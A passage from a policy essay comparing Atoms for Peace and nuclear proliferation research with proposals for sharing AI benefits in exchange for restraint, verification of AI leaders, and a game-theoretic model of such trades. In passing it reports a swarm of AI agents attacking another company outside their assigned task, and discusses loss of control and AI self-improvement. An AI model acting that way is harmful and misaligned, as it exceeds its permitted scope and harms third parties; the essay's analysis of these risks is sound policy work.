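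More recently the United States has asked some partners to give up making nuclear fuel altogether. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* discusses this condition, which its supporters call the "Gold Standard". The United Arab Emirates accepted it in 2009, and Taiwan later did too. Miller advises against insisting on it, because buyers who object can turn to Russia and other suppliers that do not require it. The United States would then lose both the sale and its influence over the buyer's nuclear programme.

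The tightening has had exceptions. In 2008, at the request of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the condition that all its facilities be under safeguards. India could again buy reactors and fuel for its civilian plants while keeping its bombs and the plants that served them. This was a discouraging precedent for nonproliferation because other states could refuse the suppliers' terms and hope for the same exemption, though India had to wait 34 years for it.

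### What the statistical studies found

Individual cases can show how civilian nuclear help contributed to a bomb, but not whether countries that received help were more likely to build one than similar countries that didn't. Several political scientists have tried to answer this with data on many countries. They disagree, in good part because they measured different kinds of help.

| Study | Kind of help | Data | Result |
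|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation* | Civilian cooperation agreements | More than 2,000 agreements, 1950–2000 | More weapons programmes and more bombs, especially among threatened states |
| Kroenig | Enrichment or reprocessing plants, bomb material, weapon designs | 156 countries, 1945–2000 | About eight times the yearly risk of getting the bomb |
| Miller | Power reactors in operation or under construction | 6,198 country-years, 1954–2000 | No clear effect on starting a weapons programme |

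Fuhrmann makes the strongest claim that ordinary civilian help does harm. He finds that even training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor makes the spread of weapons more likely, and concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. He interprets this to mean that civilian help lowers the cost of a bomb, and that a state takes advantage of this when it feels threatened. His two case studies, India and Pakistan, fit this interpretation well.

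Kroenig instead studies what he calls sensitive assistance: help with a weapon's design, a significant amount of bomb material, or help building plants that could produce such material. He counts twelve recipients, supplied by France, the Soviet Union, China, Italy, Germany and Pakistan. The United States is not among the suppliers he lists. His study is therefore evidence about the danger of sharing the most sensitive technology, but it provides little evidence against Atoms for Peace.

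Kroenig estimates that sensitive assistance raised a state's risk of acquiring the bomb by 711 percent, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivals, alliances and other factors. When he compared only states that already had a weapons programme, he found an increase of 338 percent, to a bit more than four times the risk. The second figure is probably more useful because it leaves out the many countries that never tried to get the bomb.

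These large numbers depend on very few events. Nine countries acquired the bomb in the period Kroenig studied, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. He still found an effect when he removed any one of the three, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. His definition of sensitive assistance excludes research reactors, so his data count India as a country that got the bomb without such help, even though its plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had provided.

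Kroenig reports in a footnote that countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This differs from Fuhrmann's finding, and the difference in likelihood was statistically significant in some versions of Kroenig's test. He suggests that the NPT's exchange of civilian help for a commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons may be working. Another possible explanation is that suppliers preferred to sell reactors to countries that did not want the bomb.

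Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues soon responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, and Fuhrmann took part in the exchange, published as *Correspondence* (2010). The central disagreement in this literature is whether an ordinary reactor deal is dangerous in itself or whether the danger begins with plants that make bomb material.

Brown and Kaplow studied a smaller kind of help in 2014, the technical cooperation that the IAEA gives its members. Miller cites their finding that states which received Agency aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But the Agency's projects are usually modest and seem unlikely to have given many states the means to make a bomb. Governments that already wanted nuclear weapons may have been more likely to apply for fuel-cycle help.

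### Why power reactors made so little difference

Miller asks the narrower question of whether countries building or running power reactors are more likely to start a weapons programme. In a given year, 0.25 percent of countries without a working power reactor started a weapons programme, compared with 0.17 percent of those with a working reactor. Including reactors under construction reverses the order, with 0.20 percent for countries without a nuclear energy programme and 0.51 percent for countries with one.

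Only about fifteen weapons programmes began in the whole sample, so the reversal rests on few cases, though it looks dramatic. Only one of the programmes began in a country with a working power reactor. When Miller also counts countries with reactors under construction, the number rises to about four. One of these is Iran, where work on the power reactor had stopped by the time the weapons programme began.

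Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have nuclear energy and also more able to build bombs, so Miller adjusts for this. He tries three measures of an energy programme, each with three sets of controls. In seven of the nine models, countries with nuclear energy were less likely to pursue weapons, but none of the nine effects was statistically significant at the 95 percent level. In one of the other two, an energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

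Miller acknowledges that, with so few cases, his tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Their results do make a large effect hard to believe. He also lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued the bomb, including several with threatening neighbours.

Energy programmes also gave little advantage to states that had already decided to seek the bomb. Four of the nine countries that had an energy programme during their weapons programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that did not. North Korea is counted in the second group, although foreign contractors briefly worked on power reactors there in 2002 and 2003. Moving it to the first group changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven.

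Miller doesn't deny that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that two political effects offset this. A country with a nuclear energy programme attracts attention, and it has more to lose if others punish it.

For the first effect, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing the bomb. Analysts underestimated a country's progress in about 15 percent of assessments when it had an energy programme, compared with about 52 percent when it did not. But they overestimated countries with energy programmes far more often, and were right about a third of the time in both groups. For stopping a bomb, overestimating is still the better mistake, provided it doesn't lead to a war over a weapon that doesn't exist. The comparison may be biased, because the government decides which assessments to declassify.

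The United States was also more likely to sanction a country pursuing nuclear weapons if that country had a nuclear energy programme. It had sanctions in place in 29 percent of the years in which such a country was pursuing weapons, compared with about 9 percent for countries without an energy programme.

Sweden is an example of the second effect. In the late 1940s Swedish officials planned an energy programme that could also produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s their reactors depended on American heavy water, and using it for bombs would have gone against the spirit of their agreement with Washington. They then concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States had kept the price of this uranium low to encourage that choice, and buying it meant accepting American inspections. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but each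 step in its energy programme had made the military option more awkward. The need for American supplies also helped stop weapons programmes in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s.

American help could increase a country's ability to make a bomb and still reduce its willingness to make one. This is a better argument for Atoms for Peace than the claim that the technology was harmless. But the help reduced that willingness only when the recipient depended on continuing supplies and the supplier was ready to use that dependence. Neither condition held for India's reactor, which ran on Indian fuel and already had its heavy water.

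Miller also leaves research reactors out of his comparison, which is reasonable because he is studying the effects of nuclear energy today. He adds that testing whether nuclear knowledge in general leads to weapons would be close to circular, because nobody can build a bomb without it. But research reactors and training made up much of what the United States offered in the 1950s, so his finding that power reactors did little harm can't show that Atoms for Peace as a whole did little harm.

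### Did help create the wish for a bomb, or follow it?

All of these studies face the problem that countries did not receive nuclear help at random. A government that wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors and training, so countries that received help may be more likely to build weapons even if the help made no difference.

Comparing countries that received civilian nuclear help with those that didn't can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want the bomb. Sixteen of those 20 get civilian help, and so do 24 of the other 80. A quarter of the countries that want the bomb eventually build it, with or without help. Then four of the 40 countries with help build the bomb (10 percent), compared with one of the 60 without help (1.7 percent). Countries with help are six times as likely to build it, even though the help had no effect.

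Suppliers' choices can create the opposite error. If suppliers refuse to help countries they suspect of seeking the bomb, the countries that do receive help will look unusually peaceful, and a researcher may conclude that help is safe or even that it prevents proliferation. Miller considers this possibility and finds only one country, Libya, where foreign governments prevented a power programme from starting.

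Fuhrmann's other work is relevant to which error is more likely. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) examines why suppliers sign civilian nuclear agreements and finds little support for the idea that nonproliferation guided them. Fuhrmann argues that suppliers acted strategically to strengthen their allies, to get closer to their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. A country that a supplier courts because they share an enemy may want a bomb because of that enemy, while an ally under American nuclear protection has less need of one. The suppliers' strategy could therefore bias the results in either direction, depending on which kind of partner was more common.

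To reduce the problem, Kroenig matched recipients of sensitive assistance with countries of similar wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, and found an even larger effect than before. This makes it less likely that wealth or a dangerous neighbourhood explains his result. Matching can't rule out a difference in how badly governments wanted the bomb, because no data set records that directly. France, for example, had reasons for choosing to help Israel, and Israel asked for a plutonium plant because it was already interested in the bomb.

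The problem is probably worse for Fuhrmann's agreements than for Kroenig's sensitive assistance. Agreements are easy to sign, and many lead to nothing. Miller names 24 countries that signed nuclear power agreements but never began to build a power reactor in the period Fuhrmann covers. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, pursued nuclear weapons. Other help may have contributed to those efforts, but power reactors cannot have, because the countries had none. An enrichment plant, in contrast, gives a state a means to make bomb material, whatever its reasons for wanting the plant.

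Taken together, the studies make a strong case that help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design spreads the bomb. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary reactors, especially when inspectors cover the whole programme and the owner needs foreign fuel. Research reactors and training fall in between. They helped India, but nobody has shown convincingly how often they were decisive.

### Compared with what?

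In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built bombs but gave them up. Atoms for Peace did not lead to a large number of nuclear powers.

The small number doesn't prove that the policy worked, though. Most of the countries that signed civilian agreements with the United States, such as Denmark and Portugal, would probably not have built a bomb under any policy, so they provide little evidence of its effect. It is more useful to compare what happened in the few countries that seriously considered the bomb with what would have happened there without American help.

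Even that comparison depends on what replaces the American offer. One alternative is a world where the United States offered nothing but Canada, Britain, France and the Soviet Union still supplied research reactors. Israel would still have had Dimona, China would still have had Soviet help, and India might well have had CIRUS with heavy water from elsewhere. But Sweden and Taiwan would have depended less on Washington. The bomb might have spread about as much, or somewhat more.

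If no supplier had provided any civilian help, India's test would almost certainly have come later, and Pakistan might have felt less urgency about its own programme. But withholding help would have required the suppliers to agree during the Cold War, when they were using reactors to win friends. Governments determined to have a bomb could also have built secret plants, which would have been harder to find than a public energy programme. Miller notes that in 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and expected the country to need a large foreign reactor to get the bomb. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted the work.

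The fairest comparison would be with the same offer on stricter terms. The United States and Canada could have insisted on inspections at CIRUS, ruled out every kind of nuclear explosion, asked for used fuel back, and not exported highly enriched uranium where less enriched fuel would work. These terms were technically feasible, since both superpowers already imposed some of them on other customers and suppliers adopted most of them after 1974.

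India might have refused stricter terms for the CIRUS reactor in 1956, given Homi Bhabha's strong objections to safeguards at the IAEA's founding conference that year. But in 1963 it accepted safeguards on two American power reactors at Tarapur, because it wanted the reactors and could not fuel them itself. Stricter terms for CIRUS would have forced India to choose between a foreign reactor under inspection and a slower programme of its own. Either choice would probably have delayed India's 1974 nuclear test, and neither would have deprived anyone else of electricity or medical isotopes.

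## What do the AI proposals offer, and what do they ask in return?

Suppliers sold nuclear technology on loose terms for about twenty years before they agreed on strict ones. Anyone designing a similar trade for AI can set the terms before any sharing begins, and several people have proposed some since 2024. Their plans differ most in what the leader would have to give up.

The first plans appeared in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its closest allies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) and share its peaceful uses with countries that agree not to build it. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggested that a group of states regulate their most capable AI, share its benefits and keep advanced chips from outsiders. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company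 Anthropic, outlined a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* asked what the United States could get other governments to do in return for AI's benefits.

Most later plans would require more of the leader. In 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project. That November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that would ban anyone from building it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down.

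The table lists the plans roughly in order of how much the leader gives up.

| Plan | Who shares | What they share | What others give up | What the leader gives up | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The United States and close allies | Peaceful uses of superintelligence | Their own superintelligence projects | Using it to attack members | Left open, with the IAEA as a model |
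| Amodei, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | Benefits of powerful AI | Rivals stop competing, and others support the coalition | Nothing | Left open |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall*, to secure a lead | The United States | Money, monitored access, defensive AI, protection | Some high-risk development | Nothing fixed | An international body or the parties themselves |
| Amodei, 2026 | Nobody has to | Nothing in its three steps | Nothing by agreement, but China gets no advanced chips | Some speed, within the limits of its lead | Outside evaluators inside companies |
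| O'Keefe | The states that gain most from AI | Access, computing capacity, training, cash | Unregulated frontier AI | Unregulated frontier AI and part of its gains | National regulators, international experts, other members |
| Belfield | The United States and allies | Chips and a joint project | Unregulated frontier AI | Separate national control of frontier training | An international AI agency |
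| AI Futures Project | All developers | AI research | Superintelligence until 2040 | The same, and its lead | The parties, under a verification plan |
| MIRI's treaty | Nobody has to | Existing AI stays available | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Inspectors who track chips and their use |

### Sharing in place of restraint

Aschenbrenner's plan comes closest to Atoms for Peace, which he names as a model together with the IAEA and the NPT. He describes two circles of countries. In the inner circle, the United States and other democracies would pool their resources to build superintelligence, much as the United States and Britain did for the atomic bomb in 1943. Countries in the outer circle, which could include non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the inner circle would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would not build superintelligence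 themselves, and they would follow safety rules for the AI they use and accept limits on applications with military value.

This requires much more of the recipients than Eisenhower did, since he asked them to promise nothing. It is closer to the NPT, but the leader gives even less than the nuclear powers, who at least promised to negotiate about disarmament. The promise not to attack has the same weakness as Molotov's 1954 draft, because nobody could inspect the leader's intentions.

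Aschenbrenner would make the same kind of offer to China, but only once the United States was clearly going to win. By then China would have mostly lost the race, so it would give up little by promising to drop out, and the United States would gain less from that promise. He expects that with a comfortable lead, the United States could give up some of it to work on safety. But that would be its own choice, and other countries could not force it to do so.

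Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses Atoms for Peace only briefly, in a passage that *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering AI's benefits to more and more countries. He calls this "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. In return, he asks most countries for political support for the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, but does not require forbearance. He expects forbearance only from the coalition's adversaries, who would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and take the benefits.

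The comparison fits the American military build-up of the 1950s quite well, but it fits the terms of the offer less well, because Eisenhower offered his pool to communist governments without asking them to help spread democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* also interprets Amodei as wanting to use the same technology to defeat censorship in autocracies. That would make the benefit an odd inducement for an authoritarian government, since accepting it could help bring that government down.

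Neither plan limits what the leading country may build. O'Keefe divides catastrophic risks from AI into misuse, such as using a model to make a biological weapon, and accidents, the worst of which might be losing control of a system that pursues goals on its own. If other countries hold back, there are fewer places where either can happen, but their restraint does not prevent an accident in the leading country's own laboratories. This gap was smaller with nuclear weapons, because an American bomb could go off by mistake but could not pursue goals on its own.

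The physicist Max Tegmark presses this objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that a race by the United States and its allies to build AI that matches or exceeds humans would harm American security, whatever one thinks of China. If nobody knows how to control such a system, the country that builds it first wins nothing. Defenders of the strategy can answer that one careful leader with time to spare is safer than several rivals in a hurry. I think that is true only if the leader uses the time, which neither plan requires.

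### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's plan does place a duty on the leader. It consists of three commitments that members would make together.

1. They regulate frontier AI within their own borders.
2. They share its benefits, above all with poorer members that would otherwise gain little.
3. They keep states outside the club from developing or getting hold of dangerous frontier systems, mainly by denying them chips and cloud computing.

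O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, designed these commitments to support one another. The benefits compensate members for accepting regulation and export controls. The export controls stop outsiders from attracting AI companies with lax rules, or from building on their own what members have agreed to restrict.

The regulation would start with computing power. Training a frontier model takes so much of it that governments could find possible developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing, while leaving nearly everyone else alone. Evaluators would then test a new model for specific dangerous capabilities before its developer released it. If the model had none, the agreement would not cover it, and each country could treat it as it liked. For a dangerous model, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. O'Keefe expects ordinary safeguards and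 law enforcement to be enough in many cases.

He sensibly leaves the content of the safety standards open, since a treaty that fixed the technical standards in detail could soon be out of date. Developers train models to behave well partly by having people judge their answers. This works for a paragraph of text, but it gets harder as AI systems take on work that people struggle to evaluate.

The same standards would apply to any frontier system that a company developed or used in a member country, including the United States, and every member could build frontier AI if it followed them. This is an important difference from the NPT, where the right to have nuclear weapons depends on whether a country tested one before 1967. In return, members would give up the freedom to build frontier AI without safety rules and to sell advanced chips to non-members.

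In practice, American companies would still do most frontier AI development, at least at first. O'Keefe pointed out in 2024 that the leading developers, the largest cloud companies and the maker of the best AI chips were all American. Equal rules would not make Nigeria or Brazil an equal competitor. The duty to share benefits is supposed to make up for this.

That duty would fall on the states that would by default gain most from frontier AI. O'Keefe suggests it could take forms including cheaper access to finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. He wants recipients to choose among these and to help design the whole agreement from the beginning. His practical reasons for generosity are that some developing countries feel the IAEA's help has fallen short of what it promised, and that China offers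 technological aid with fewer conditions.

However, he gives no amounts and admits that nobody yet knows what a fair scheme would look like. Without those details, the duty would be as hard to enforce as the NPT's promise of civilian technology.

The benefits also have to be safe to give. O'Keefe warns that a member might take chips or model weights and then leave the club. This is a reason to prefer benefits that end with membership, such as API access.

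The plan depends on the threat of losing access to the semiconductor supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, and an expelled member would lose that access. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. When he wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the machines that print their finest patterns. O'Keefe expects the club to look at first like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

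He compares the role of chips to that of highly enriched uranium, but concedes that chips have a much wider range of harmless uses. A country can generate electricity without highly enriched uranium by using other fuel, but without advanced chips or foreign cloud services it could fall behind in medicine, science and much of its economy. I think this makes the threat of being left out stronger than the nuclear one, and harsher for a poor country that doesn't want to build anything dangerous.

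The plan also depends on whether China succeeds in making its own advanced chips. If it does, withholding chips will be much less effective, and O'Keefe says the club would be seriously weakened unless it let China in. He leaves open whether only democracies could join. If China joined, the club would need standards that both the American and Chinese governments trusted, and the United States could no longer rely mainly on its allies to enforce them.

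Belfield's proposal has much the same foundation. Countries would regulate frontier AI at home, and an international agency modelled on the IAEA would check that their rules were good enough. A state whose rules failed the check could not import advanced chips. Belfield adds the joint project, in which the American government, its allies and companies would train frontier AI together. The allies would get some say over how the technology develops, which is power sharing in Justen's sense. But concentrating the training in one project would again divide countries inside the frontier programme from those outside it, which O'Keefe's rules avoid.

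### Buying time to slow down

Justen sees two uses for AI's benefits. The first is to build a coalition like O'Keefe's, and the second is to secure the American lead. If two countries are nearly tied, neither can pause to test its systems without falling behind. With a secure lead, the United States could slow down for safety research and evaluations, and introduce the systems into society more carefully.

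The United States would make different offers to different countries. A competitor might get specialised AI models that are more useful for defence than for attack. In exchange, it would stop certain kinds of high-risk development and promise not to steal American model weights. An ally such as Taiwan might get money and stronger military protection. In exchange, it would keep supplying the United States with chips and support tougher sanctions and export controls against competitors. The United States could thus be rewarding a competitor for holding back while also rewarding that competitor's suppliers for cutting it off. The competitor might reasonably see this as pressure, however good the offer was.

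The United States would not have to share its best models. Justen suggests sharing models built for a single purpose, such as healthcare, or general models one to three generations behind the best. The United States could also limit how fast a recipient could run a model, or how many copies it could run at once.

Some of the benefits on Justen's list are forms of self-restraint. The United States could commit, in a way others could verify, not to build AI systems with certain offensive capabilities. It could also promise to forgo some forms of surveillance. A rival that worries about an AI-assisted attack may want such a commitment more than money, and unlike money, the commitment doesn't help the rival build anything.

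The exchange does not commit the United States to slowing down, though. Once the rival holds back, the United States could slow down or use the time to get further ahead. Sharing would secure the leader's self-restraint only if the leader promised it as part of the deal, for example by agreeing to hold its next generation of models until they had passed certain tests. The rival would then get a safer leader as well as the benefits.

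In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* still called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and described access to chips as the most important ingredient. But in September Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task.

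He proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

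None of these steps offers benefits to a rival that holds back. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian states, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model).

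In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead, deny chips to their rivals and win other countries over with benefits. In 2026 he still wants them to stay ahead and deny chips, but he now asks the leading companies to limit themselves, and his three steps don't include the benefits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, goes further and outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also repeats his view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable.

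Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and argues that the head of a technology company should not make recommendations about American diplomacy. He also sees distillation as a commercial problem more than a threat to national security. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but distillation can also be a security threat, since anything that helps rivals catch up faster leaves American companies less time to slow down without being overtaken.

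That time may be short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind. That is less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes a slowdown could add before models reach critical levels of capability. However, the ChinaTalk article also estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not use American companies' outputs and proven methods. Measures against copying and theft might therefore roughly double the lead.

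A slowdown would also give Chinese companies fewer new American models to learn from. Suppose learning from these models saves them six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. The Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two sides may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, and that it may not need an agreement with China to do so.

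If this is right, the leader can slow down moderately without offering anyone something in return for holding back. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that a moderate slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and the American lead is much shorter than that. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

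The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. If the leader is 14 months ahead and the work takes one year, it can do the work alone. If the work takes five years, the rival would have to hold back for the remaining 46 months. Tighter export controls could lengthen the lead, though hardly by that much. To get the rest of the time, the leader would have to offer the rival benefits, restraint of its own, or both. Nobody knows how long the work will take, and it seems unwise to choose a plan that only works if it takes one year.

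### Plans that bind the leader and everyone else

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 hardly relies on benefits. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computing that anyone may use to train a model and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check what they are used for. People could keep using existing AI systems. The leader in AI would have to give up the same things as everyone else, so the treaty is arms control rather than a trade of benefits for restraint. The leader would still lose more, because it was closer to getting what everyone gives up.

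Nicholas Emery-Xu and his co-authors have considered an international monopoly, in which only an international body would be allowed to develop the most dangerous systems. This is similar to the American plan of 1946. The leading country would give up its own programme, but the technology would continue to advance under joint control. Countries would share the gains because they owned the technology jointly, so no single country would have the gains to begin with.

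*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, combines strict limits with sharing on a very large scale. It presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as the least bad plan the group knows of. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. Meanwhile, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

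This is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's plan, which would share benefits so that other countries don't try to catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues would help them catch up, while common limits keep everyone, including the leader, from going further. In Justen's terms this is power sharing, because publishing research gives others the ability to build. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, helps explain why Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer this approach. It ended either in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. An offer that left one country in control of the technology might prevent extinction but would do little to prevent the concentration of power.

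The scenario also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The name recalls the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Here the threat is presumably to data centres, so a country that cheated would risk losing its chips.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. This criticism is fair if the plan is read as a forecast, but weaker if it is read as a recommendation. Plans that require nothing of the leader also need political luck, since they depend on a rival agreeing to stop competing in return for benefits.

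Semafor points out that even if frontier development stopped today, existing AI could support years of innovation and growth, provided companies built the data centres to run it. The leader could therefore limit its own development and still have plenty to share.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a plan for slowing down American AI companies, gives some idea of the amounts. Companies would move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for such research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. Safety research and safeguards also get more.

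The company would then have about 2.7 times as much capacity for customers as before, without buying more chips. A government could direct some of this to countries that had agreed to hold back, so self-restraint would help to provide the capacity being shared. Larsen and Dean's proposal, which aims at slowing down, does not include this use of the extra capacity, and the companies would want to sell it at full price. But it suggests that the choice between sharing benefits and limiting oneself is less stark for AI than it was for bombs. An American decision to build fewer weapons in the 1950s would have freed some uranium for reactors abroad, but there were hardly any power reactors to use it.

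Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting such research to 15 percent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They doubt this would be enough, and would use the year to negotiate something more lasting, such as their own project's plan or MIRI's treaty.

### Who would check the leader?

A rival that holds back will want to know whether the leader is keeping its promises. If the leader has promised only to share benefits, the rival only needs to check that they arrive. Verification becomes a serious problem once the leader has also promised to regulate or slow down.

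O'Keefe does not think states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, so the body would publish standards for each government to write into its own laws. International experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomats. These methods work better against a small member than against the United States. The most influential states would be the main enforcers, even though they most need checking.

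The penalty for a violation is losing access to chips and software, but this would be harder to impose on the United States because it produces much of both. Still, its allies would have more leverage over it than the IAEA's members had. If Taiwan stopped supplying chips and the Netherlands stopped supplying the machines to make them, American AI development would suffer badly. Both would be very reluctant to do this, especially Taiwan, which depends on American protection. O'Keefe expects that allies may ask for formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of stronger members, and securing those procedures would be a good use of their leverage.

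Government projects are harder still. O'Keefe says his plan probably works best if private companies do most of the frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A state that builds its own systems for military use, or depends on a company that does, has less reason to regulate strictly. A national security exception, like the one in the American offer to the IAEA, could exempt the most capable models, because the same general-purpose model can write software for both a bank and an army.

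Amodei's embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They should help the public and the American government find out whether a company is keeping its promises, but they would do less to reassure the Chinese government, which did not choose them and has no particular reason to believe them.

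Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. This might be easier to extend to foreigners, because an auditor who counts computing hours doesn't necessarily have to learn how a model works. But a company could describe research on more capable models as safety research, and the auditor would need to know what the work was for to catch this.

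Other writers want the checks to be international from the start. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI, and for a body, outside any one coalition, that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The paper would also give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central part in setting the standards. This would answer the complaint about one-sided inspections at the IAEA's founding conference, but the United States and China would have to accept the authority of a body that neither controlled.

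A narrower agreement between the two governments may be more realistic. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore what the two could verify, and argue that better verification could let them cooperate on more risks. According to Shultz, even Amodei, who is sceptical of broad agreements with China, told CBS News that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Such a treaty would not require benefit sharing, because each side would already gain from the other's compliance.

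## When would a rival accept such a trade?

Asking a rival to give up advanced AI altogether is a much bigger request than asking it to give up AI-made biological weapons. A rival that thinks it can still win the race will want a lot in return for leaving it, while a leader that feels sure of winning has little reason to offer anything. Whether a trade suits both depends largely on how far ahead the leader is.

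Stafford and Trager built their mathematical model to study this problem and found that, when a lot depends on winning, a trade works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Their paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and GovAI's list of papers, *International institutions and agreements*, still listed that version in June 2026.

### The rules of the model

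Two states each have a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader has more units than the laggard. Time passes in periods of four steps each.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery, which adds one unit to that state's stock. It may also cause an accident, which hurts both states.
3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be the final breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. The race then ends. Neither state knows beforehand how much knowledge the breakthrough requires.
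4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead can give the other some of its knowledge.

Discoveries happen by chance, so a laggard that keeps researching can catch up with the leader and even overtake it. Knowledge it receives from the leader carries no risk of accidents, because the leader has already tried it out.

Both states earn something from their knowledge in every period. A unit is worth α (alpha) in total. If both states have it, each gets α/2, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of α. With A₁ units for the leader and A₂ for the laggard, the payoffs in one period are:

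- Leader: (α/2) × A₂ + α × (A₁ − A₂)
- Laggard: (α/2) × A₂

Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has three units and the laggard has one. The leader gets 0.45 from the unit they share and 1.80 from the two it has to itself, or 2.25 altogether. The laggard gets 0.45. If the leader shares another unit, its own payoff falls to 1.80 and the laggard's rises to 0.90. The combined payoff is 2.70 either way, so the leader loses exactly what the laggard gains.

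After the breakthrough, the winner also gets τ (tau) in every later period, and the loser loses κ (kappa).

### Why the leader might share anyway

Under the deal that Stafford and Trager study, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does research, the deal ends for good and both race.

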